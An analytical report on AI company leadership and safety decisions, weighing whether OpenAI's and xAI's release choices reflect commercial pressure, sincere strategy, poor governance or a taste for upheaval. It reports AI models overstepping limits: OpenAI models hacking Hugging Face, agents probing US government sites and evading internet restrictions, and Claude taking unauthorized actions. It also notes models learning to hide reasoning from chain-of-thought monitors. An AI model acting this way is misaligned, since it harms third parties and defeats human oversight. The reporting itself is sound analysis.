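When several people must agree on a release, one person's unusual desire for upheaval has less effect. Suppose 5% of potential leaders want upheaval enough to approve a reckless release. If one leader decides alone, there is a 5% chance that the leader is one of them. If seven directors, chosen independently, decide by majority vote, at least four would have to want upheaval that much, and the chance of that is about 1 in 5,000. This protection disappears if the founder chooses directors who share the founder's desire for upheaval or are unwilling to object.

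Investors make a similar argument for accountability. In a letter to SpaceX, CII (2026), an association of large American investors, cited its principle that each share should carry one vote, so that the board answers to all shareholders. But shareholders might not use that power to demand more safety, because those who care mainly about returns may be happy to leave a successful founder alone. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

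A founder with enough votes can refuse to release a profitable product that seems dangerous, even if every other shareholder objects. This could explain why founder-led companies had fewer recalls in the study by Wowak and colleagues, if those companies were more careful rather than hiding problems.

Founder control can be unsafe even if founders are, on average, more cautious than boards. Imagine ten companies whose boards all accept a 1% chance of disaster, and another ten whose founders have complete control. Nine of the founders accept only 0.5%, but the tenth accepts 5%, so the founders' average limit is 0.95%. If all twenty companies develop a system with a 3% chance of causing a disaster, the tenth founder releases it and the other nineteen companies hold it back. A faulty treadmill harms the customers of one company, but a sufficiently dangerous AI system could harm everyone, including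 the customers of the nineteen companies that waited.

Founder control also makes a company's choices better evidence of its leader's priorities, though not of the motive behind them, because one person can overrule everyone else. If a board, a trust and a group of co-founders all influence a decision, an early release is weak evidence of what the chief executive wants.

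## OpenAI: release decisions and the dispute with its board

Outsiders know an unusual amount about how OpenAI makes release decisions, mainly because Elon Musk sued the company. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business. At the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, several former directors and executives testified about how Altman had run the company.

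At least four explanations could fit the decisions they described, and each should leave different traces.

| Explanation | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Taste for upheaval | Leaders pick the more disruptive of two equally profitable options, and resist limits that would bind everyone |
| Commercial aim | Release dates follow competitors' plans, revenue and fundraising |
| Sincere strategy | Weak systems come out early, powerful ones wait, and lessons from one release change the next |
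| Poor governance | Directors and reviewers learn of decisions late, even when telling them would have cost nothing |

A company might hurry to beat a competitor, believe that hurrying helps society, and neglect to tell its directors, all at the same time.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview", and said it wanted users to help find the system's strengths and weaknesses. It had trained the system with human feedback to reduce harmful and false answers. Developers could already pay to use similar models, so the release made few new dangerous capabilities available.

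The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI executives had ordered ChatGPT's release only about two weeks before it launched. Some feared a competitor would release a chatbot first. They also hoped feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4, which was nearly ready.

Helen Toner, then a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Toner said in recorded testimony that this did not surprise her because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She had come to believe that Altman was "not motivated" to help the board oversee the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) also describes her testimony that directors were routinely left uninformed.

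Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but her account agrees with Toner's.

OpenAI's staff expected ChatGPT to cause very little upheaval, whereas someone who wanted upheaval would presumably have launched it expecting some. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that employees had bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days.

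Fear of competitors explains the timing of the launch better, and the choice of an older model fits a wish to learn while mistakes would do little harm. Neither explains why the directors weren't told. Emailing them would have taken minutes and wouldn't have delayed the launch, so the omission looks like poor governance. If Toner is right that such omissions were routine, Altman probably made no special effort to hide this launch.

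### GPT-4 in India

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called to testify, said Microsoft gave some users of its Bing search engine in India an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. When another former employee described the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed to The New York Times that it had run small trials without the board's review.

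According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous. She worried about the precedent, because a company whose technology is growing more powerful needs safety processes that people follow reliably. If staff skip one review in ten, a dangerous system is released without review once in 10,000 releases when one system in 1,000 is dangerous, and once in 50 when one in five is.

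The most likely reason for the early test is commercial, because Microsoft was trying to take search users from Google. It is hard to infer Altman's own tastes from the test, since Microsoft deployed the model. The test is also hard to reconcile with a sincere strategy of learning from each release, because the reviewers who should have learned from it had not yet examined the model. Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests that its early processes were generally weak.

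Testimony by Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, concerned Altman more directly. She said he had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the safety board to review a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Altman had advised Y Combinator to ask applicants how they had beaten a system, but her testimony does not show that he was trying to beat one here. He may have wanted to avoid a review simply because he was in a hurry, or he may have misunderstood the lawyers and made the statement honestly.

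### The removal and return of Altman

The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had spent about a year gathering evidence for other directors, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a memo accusing Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying".

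Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner said a conversation Sutskever initiated with her was a starting point for Altman's dismissal. She said there was no single cause, and that the directors had seen a pattern in Altman's behavior that "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

McCauley testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. The nonprofit board was supposed to control the business but knew it mainly through Altman, so it depended on what he chose to tell it. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the early deployment in India was one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. McCauley also discussed an episode in which Altman allegedly misled another director about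 whether she wanted Toner removed. Toner had recently co-written a paper suggesting that ChatGPT's launch had pushed competitors to cut corners.

Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was "creating chaos" and had sometimes deceived her. She was describing distrust among executives, not the destruction covered by the Need for Chaos scale, and she did not say that Altman enjoyed creating chaos.

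She also wanted him to stay. Khaleej Times reports that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever joined them in signing a letter calling for Altman's return, and testified that he was trying to save the company. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

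A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that Sam Altman's dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The distinction is not entirely clear, because the directors' examples of Altman's lack of candor included a product launch and skipped safety reviews, and a board cannot check safety decisions if it doubts what the chief executive tells it.

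Still, all of these complaints are about Altman's candor and resistance to oversight, and they don't establish his motives. An executive might keep directors uninformed to earn money sooner, to protect a plan he believed in, to keep power, or because he loved disruption. None of the four cited a love of disruption in the testimony that reporters described.

### Altman's answers and the verdict

Altman took the stand on May 12, 2026, and rejected the testimony that he was dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. When Musk's lawyer asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

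Altman argued that OpenAI could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI only by becoming a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He also said the founders had not wanted any one person to control artificial general intelligence, however good that person's intentions. OpenAI's current rules only partly fit that aim, because Altman makes the final decision on releases, though the board can reverse it.

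Musk's side mostly accused Altman of seeking money. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, the core claim was that insiders were enriched at a charity's expense. Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a financial interest, including the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Musk had an incentive to allege the worst motive his lawyers could support, so his focus on greed is slight evidence that Altman did not have a taste for upheaval. It is only slight because the legal claims were about a charity's money, and a love of disruption would not have helped to prove them.

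On May 18, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, telling the court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes what the witnesses said about Altman.

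Some witnesses had reasons to dislike Altman or want OpenAI to do badly. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Murati and Sutskever had founded competing companies. But Murati and Sutskever had also supported Altman's return, so hostility alone is a poor explanation for their testimony. Sutskever's memo is especially useful because he wrote it before the dismissal, when he could not have known there would be a lawsuit.

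### Reports of shorter testing

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before its general release in March 2023. Later models reportedly had much less time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had squeezed tests of GPT-4o's most serious risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. GPT-4o launched one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

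The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Automation can replace weeks of repetitive checks, so shorter testing is not always worse. But it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which are the most likely to take months to find.

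A commercial motive fits these reports best. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He did not accuse the company's leaders of recklessness for its own sake. OpenAI has since recruited cautious people. In February 2026 it hired its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, and Altman said he would "sleep better tonight" because of it.

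### The case for releasing early and often

OpenAI has long defended early release as a way to make AI safer. In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman argued that introducing AI in small steps, rather than jumping suddenly from weak systems to very powerful ones, gives people and institutions time to understand it, adjust the economy and write regulations.

Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", meaning that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Early release also uncovers faults that developers miss, because millions of users will try things that a few hundred testers would not. OpenAI still makes this case in its account of a model that works on tasks for long periods, writing that lessons from deployment can lead to stronger tests and safeguards "before access expands".

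The argument for early release works when a weak system is likely to share a powerful system's faults. Suppose a fault does 1 unit of harm if users first find it in a weak system and 1,000 if they first find it in a powerful one. If there is a 90% chance that the weak system has the fault too, releasing it early and fixing what users find lowers the expected harm from 1,000 to about 101. But if the fault appears only in powerful systems, as an ability to break into well-defended networks might, early release doesn't reduce the harm.

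A company following the strategy should release weak systems quickly and powerful ones slowly, and OpenAI's record fits that pattern in some respects. The company launched ChatGPT with an older model and held GPT-4 back for months. In 2026 it at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

Reported testing times fell from months to days while the models grew more capable, which does not fit OpenAI's strategy of releasing models so that society has time to adapt. The company's treatment of its board is also hard to reconcile with that strategy, since it could have begun by informing its own directors. And ChatGPT's success led Google and others to hurry out competing products, so its release may have reduced the time society had to adapt.

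Altman's essay had already listed an unsafe race among the possible downsides of releasing systems, along with help for malicious users and "social and economic disruptions". He said OpenAI would change its plans if the downsides came to outweigh the benefits. Someone seeking disruption would count it as a benefit, but would be unlikely to admit that in a public essay.

### The July 2026 incident and the first pause

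During testing in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and, according to Fortune, four other services. Early release could not have prevented the break-ins, because they happened before the public had access to the models.

OpenAI made the relevant safety decision before the incident, when it chose to concentrate its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered most dangerous. In its August post on pacing development, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models could use software tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called closely watching what agents do "101 of agent monitoring".

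Monitoring takes computing power that a company could use for research, so a wish to save it may have influenced the decision. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki blamed misjudgment, which is at least as plausible. A desire for disruption explains little here, since the company gained nothing from the break-in and, by outside estimates, spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate it.

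Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without identifying who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, and Altman called the event "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Two days later, Brockman avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still under way. OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the investigation (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The committee gave the board a formal role in the response, which it did not have in the launch of ChatGPT.

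The two-week pause that followed was the first time OpenAI had stopped parts of its development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the later delay to Astra might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. Meanwhile, the company moved resources toward safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Altman told TIME, in an interview quoted by Forkast, that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum".

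OpenAI limited what it promised, stating in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides figures for estimating how much the later restrictions on Astra slowed the company. In the week after August 7, when OpenAI tightened security for Astra, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, where use rose by 17%, enough to offset about 85% of the decline.

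Those percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power covered by the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions slowed work on the most dangerous model but left most other training intact. That was a sensible response if Astra was the main danger, but it would do little about any danger from the overall speed of progress. Computing use had fallen more sharply in late July, when OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used in training and then restored it with tighter restrictions.

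A leader who strongly wanted upheaval would have had little reason to accept either measure, but OpenAI had commercial reasons to accept them. It had filed confidentially for a share sale in June, and customers and investors had just learned that its models had attacked another company. It had also promised in writing to pause at the threshold that Astra appeared to reach. The pause is consistent with sincere concern but does not prove it.

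### The August training run and Pachocki's essay

OpenAI began the largest planned run on August 28, ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. It released Astra on September 3. Three days later, Pachocki published an essay warning against the race that OpenAI was helping to lead.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and cannot fully explain what they have made. Training rewards a system for behaving well in familiar situations, but nobody can be sure how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI has mainly checked this by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable as models get better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing their reasoning down.

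He concludes that no developer has solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He calls racing ahead at all costs "absurd", hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety requirements.

Pachocki nevertheless wants OpenAI to keep building. He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI, such as by securing computer networks. He also argues that safety methods have often come from progress in AI itself. Reading a chain of thought, for example, became possible only after developers built models that reason in writing. And he believes a company must stay at the frontier to influence what happens there.

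These reasons fit a sincere strategy, and the last one also suits a company that wants to win. Upheaval is not a goal in any of them. The argument about defense is strongest for systems that OpenAI uses to find and repair weaknesses, and weaker for those it sells to everyone. Pachocki himself warns that the need for defenses must not become an "excuse for recklessness".

His request for common limits counts most against the accusation, because someone seeking disruption would be expected to oppose them. However, he does not make the final decision on releases, and OpenAI's lobbying has not always matched his essay. Axios reported that Alex Bores, the New York legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for publicly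 reporting serious incidents.

Two days after the essay appeared, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said they were racing to build systems that could improve themselves. Pachocki also described a race, which a company might join because it fears losing rather than because its leaders enjoy danger.

Pachocki had not called for an immediate halt, and by late August OpenAI had put much of its new monitoring in place, so starting the new run before publishing such a warning was not necessarily hypocritical, though it could look that way. Whether a longer pause would have been wiser depends on how well the monitoring worked.

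### More pauses in the fall

On September 20, soon after the new safeguards were introduced, an OpenAI agent in a training environment got around restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI said it would not restart the affected run, and would begin a new one with more training to keep the model within its instructions.

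On September 25, four weeks after starting its largest run, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

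The company had evidently learned from July, when nobody was watching the models that attacked Hugging Face. The second pause also suggests that its safeguards in August were incomplete. This sequence fits a sincere strategy well, since the company used what it learned from one failure to respond to the next. The original failure fits poor governance, and the decision to restart may too, though the monitoring system worked as intended when it caught the fault within minutes.

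Anthropic had been confident that it would not need to pause training, but by the end of August it too had paused some, after its AI model Claude took unauthorized actions, according to Mills and Sabin (2026) in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause covered some reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had stopped. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to 北京商报.

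On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The initial stage of training would now start in January at the earliest, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei still considered a complete halt to AI development impossible and undesirable.

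Commercial pressure may also have affected the timing of this delay. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier, so it could afford to wait. But a delay also gives competitors time to catch up, and in September, before the company had the money, Amodei had called for a slower pace.

OpenAI and Anthropic have different leaders, boards and reputations for caution, yet both paused some of the same kind of training within about six weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure. If their leaders' desire for disruption had been the main influence, their responses should have differed more. Similar incidents, public pressure and technical problems explain the responses better.

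## xAI: speed and loose limits on Grok

Of all the leaders of frontier AI developers, Elon Musk has stated preferences that most closely match his company's reported safety decisions. In February 2026, days after two more co-founders left xAI, he told its staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration." He has also defended giving xAI's chatbot, Grok, fewer limits than its competitors have.

Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that his next sentence was "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader." He was recommending speed as a way to win, as any executive whose company was behind might have done, whether or not they wanted disruption.

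Grok's "Unhinged Mode" is better evidence of a deliberate choice. xAI offered it in February 2025, and the company's FAQ page described the answers as "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The mode does little harm when users have asked to be insulted. But Musk defended Grok's loose limits more generally, saying they made it "maximally truth-seeking", and accused OpenAI of building "woke AI".

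In July 2025 this approach led to a public failure. Musk announced on July 4 that xAI had significantly "improved" Grok. In the following days Grok praised Hitler and repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). xAI apologized and said it had not intended this behavior. It blamed an update that, among other instructions, told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

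### What former employees say

In February 2026 two anonymous former employees described xAI to The Verge for *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). One said "Safety is a dead org at xAI". He said the company had let its safety team go and did little to review models beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. The other said engineers sent changes straight to the public product, for a long time without any human review. He also said Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him".

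This testimony connects a leader's taste with weak safeguards more directly than any comparable testimony about OpenAI or Anthropic. But it is one person's interpretation of what Musk thinks, and Field quotes no message or order from Musk confirming it. The same person also said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, but his former colleague contradicted this by mentioning filters.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, Musk's social network. Two people told the reporters that the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people doing similar work.

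Musk responded to criticism that xAI had no safety department by saying that "everyone's job is safety". He said Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either, yet made the safest cars and rockets. But American cars must meet federal safety standards, and SpaceX needs a government license to launch a rocket. xAI largely decided for itself how to test Grok. Making everyone responsible also leaves it unclear who can stop a release. Safety staff at X told the Post that they had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with their concerns.

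Musk was well placed to influence these decisions. One of Field's sources said that staff settled many release questions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The other said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." Since the merger with SpaceX, Musk's votes have also protected him from dismissal.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

A lawsuit by the former xAI engineer Devin Kim gives a different account of Musk's role. Kim joined in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for complaining that it neglected safety, just before he was due to present on the subject to the company's leaders. He says he had warned that Grok was virtually certain to lead the company into unlawful acts, "from fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction".

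According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing. He alleges that his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's directives and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment when Kim filed the suit in June 2026. His claims remain allegations, and he has a reason to say that Musk wanted the same things he did.

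If Kim is right, the main obstacle was a manager below Musk, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Musk saw safety as censorship. Both accounts could be true if Musk wanted tests for dangerous weapons but disliked limits on offensive language. Musk might also have given the right instructions and failed to enforce them. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that Ba led xAI's research and safety work until he left in February 2026. Siddiqui and colleagues' sources said Musk had been a constant presence at xAI's offices since May 2025, four months before Kim's dismissal.

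### Sexualized images

The best-documented safety decisions at xAI concern sexual content. In spring 2025 the company asked employees who helped train Grok to sign a waiver agreeing to be exposed to sexual and violent material. Former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI had once advised several teams to skip such material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but had changed this by the summer. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone.

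The same sources said Musk was promoting a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which counts how long people spend talking to Grok. The company released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion. Its instructions, which the Post obtained and verified, were to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to act extremely jealous. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

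In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days starting December 29, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal. His statement does not directly contradict the estimate, because the Center counted all sexualized images, not only naked ones.

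The company restricted the tools in stages:

1. xAI at first answered press questions with "legacy media lies", and X then warned that it would punish users who made illegal images, according to Salvaggio (2026).
2. It limited image generation to paying customers. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm suing on behalf of minors, alleges that xAI then advertised its "Spicy Mode" as a premium benefit.
3. In mid-January Musk's companies said they would block images of real people in revealing clothing, but only where the law prohibits them, as PBS reported. The Post found that Americans could still make such images in the Grok app.
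4. xAI began recruiting more safety staff, including someone to build systems that detect abuse and protect children.

Despite these steps, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website that June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Clubic also reported that SpaceX, in its filing for a share sale, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. That is less than 0.05% of the merger's reported $1.25 trillion valuation of SpaceX and xAI, so the expected penalties alone gave the company little financial reason to be careful.

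### Regulators and the company's reply

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January 2026. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. The Commission had not announced a decision by early December, when Vergnolle (2026) published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. European law requires very large platforms to identify the risks their services create, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk assessments covered Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

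Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that they removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product", and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) notes that both suits draw heavily on journalists' investigations, so they do not independently confirm what former employees said.

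Virginia's most useful evidence is Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its behavior, because xAI published it. According to the lawsuit, xAI used the prompt to tell Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. The instruction may have had an innocent purpose, such as preventing needless refusals, since a 19-year-old is both a teenager and an adult, but it was dangerous for a tool that could edit photographs to make people appear undressed.

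Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported the response from SpaceX Super Intelligence, as xAI is now called. The company said that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways around them. It wants the authorities to prosecute users who try to make such images. In July it had sued a South Carolina man who it alleges used Grok to make child abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI was then facing lawsuits that blamed it for what Grok produced. Users who deliberately make illegal images are responsible for them, but that does not excuse a developer who ignored warnings that users would do so.

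### Musk's support for limits on AI

Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors. In 2014 he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". His argument with Larry Page over whether AI should replace humanity was one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on all developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In August 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, the safety bill that a16z and Y Combinator opposed.

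Someone who wanted upheaval would probably resist rules that bind every developer. Musk's support for the six-month pause is weak evidence against that motive, because he was starting xAI at the time and a pause would have helped him catch up. His support for SB 1047 is stronger evidence, because the bill would not have stopped OpenAI from training new models and would have imposed costs on xAI too.

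xAI has also published safety rules. Its risk management framework of August 2025 includes numerical limits, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules lack, though they apply to test results and not to the chance of a disaster. Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. On a test of whether a model lies under pressure, it must lie less than half the time. Grok 4 passed with a rate of 43%, which shows how lenient that limit is. The framework concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a company could follow it and still release the image tools.

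xAI sometimes published safety information only after releasing a model. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without the public safety report that most competitors provide for their best models. According to Fortune (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no details of the results. xAI published a model card, which summarizes a model's tests and safeguards, six weeks after the launch. Until then, millions of people were using a model whose tests outsiders could not check, though the delay does not mean that the tests were poor.

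### The 2018 meeting and the Grok 4 launch

Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified for the company in May 2026 in the lawsuit that Musk later lost. He said Musk's impatience was already causing concern in 2018. He described a staff meeting that year at which Musk, who was leaving OpenAI's board, said he was unhappy with the company's progress against Google's DeepMind and wanted to work independently so he could move faster.

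Achiam told Musk that a race to build artificial general intelligence was unsafe. By Achiam's account, Musk became defensive and called him a "jackass". Colleagues later gave Achiam a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), Musk's lawyer established that Achiam's shares in OpenAI were worth more than $10 million, which gave him a financial interest in the company winning. But Achiam said 50 or 60 people attended the meeting, which would have made an invented story easy to expose. His testimony shows that Musk disliked being challenged about speed. Musk said he wanted to move fast to beat a competitor.

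For critics, Musk's remarks at the Grok 4 launch are a better hint that he has a taste for upheaval. He asked whether AI would be good or bad for humanity and predicted that it would most likely be good. He then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be: "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Fortune (2025) and Scientific American (2025) both reported the remark with his optimistic prediction, which a shortened quotation can leave out.

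The remark suggests that Musk places some value on seeing superhuman AI arrive, even if it goes badly. In the earlier formula for acceptable risk, that would be a positive D. But wanting to see an event is different from wanting to cause it. Someone might travel a long way to watch a volcano erupt and still prevent the eruption if they could.

In 2024 Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 to 20%, within the range Dario Amodei gave in 2023. This doesn't settle whether Musk seeks disruption either. Like Amodei, he could accept such odds because he expects great benefits or believes that others will build AI anyway.

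### Provocation, free speech or catching up

xAI's haste to catch up explains the timing of its decisions well. Both of Field's sources said the company was playing catch-up, and one complained that it took "almost zero risky bet". A leader who loved novelty or upheaval would more likely have pushed for products that nobody else had tried. In March 2026 Musk admitted that xAI "wasn't built right" and said he was rebuilding it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). Platformer's *Did xAI just concede the AI race?* argues that he would not have made his later deal with Anthropic if he had been ahead.

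Loose limits also brought in users, at least for a while. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from January 1 to 19, 2026, than in the same period of December. Musk boasted about its place in the app store rankings during the scandal. French prosecutors suspect that he encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, which would be a financial motive. Musk had earlier called the French investigation a political attack.

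But competition does not explain why xAI tried to catch up in this way. Other companies also wanted more users, but most kept strict limits on editing pictures of real people. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike" other image-editing services. Musk's attitudes probably contributed to that difference.

xAI's rules for Grok fit an opposition to speech limits. Blocking images only where they are illegal is consistent with believing that the law should be the only limit on expression. Musk's comment that Grok should allow nudity of imaginary adults, as an R-rated film does, fits the same principle. Other conduct fits less well. In February 2025 xAI briefly told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the instruction without permission,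 that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it as soon as users noticed. If so, the incident is better evidence of weak review than of Musk's principles. Ani's jealousy has no obvious connection with free speech, since it was meant to keep people talking.

A liking for provocation would explain the tone. xAI could have loosened Grok's political limits without selling an "Unhinged Mode", and Musk appeared to encourage the undressing trend in his own posts. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, said he often showed her messages telling xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for unapologetically blunt. She is in a custody dispute with him and was a target of the undressing images, so her account is weaker evidence than the messages themselves would be.

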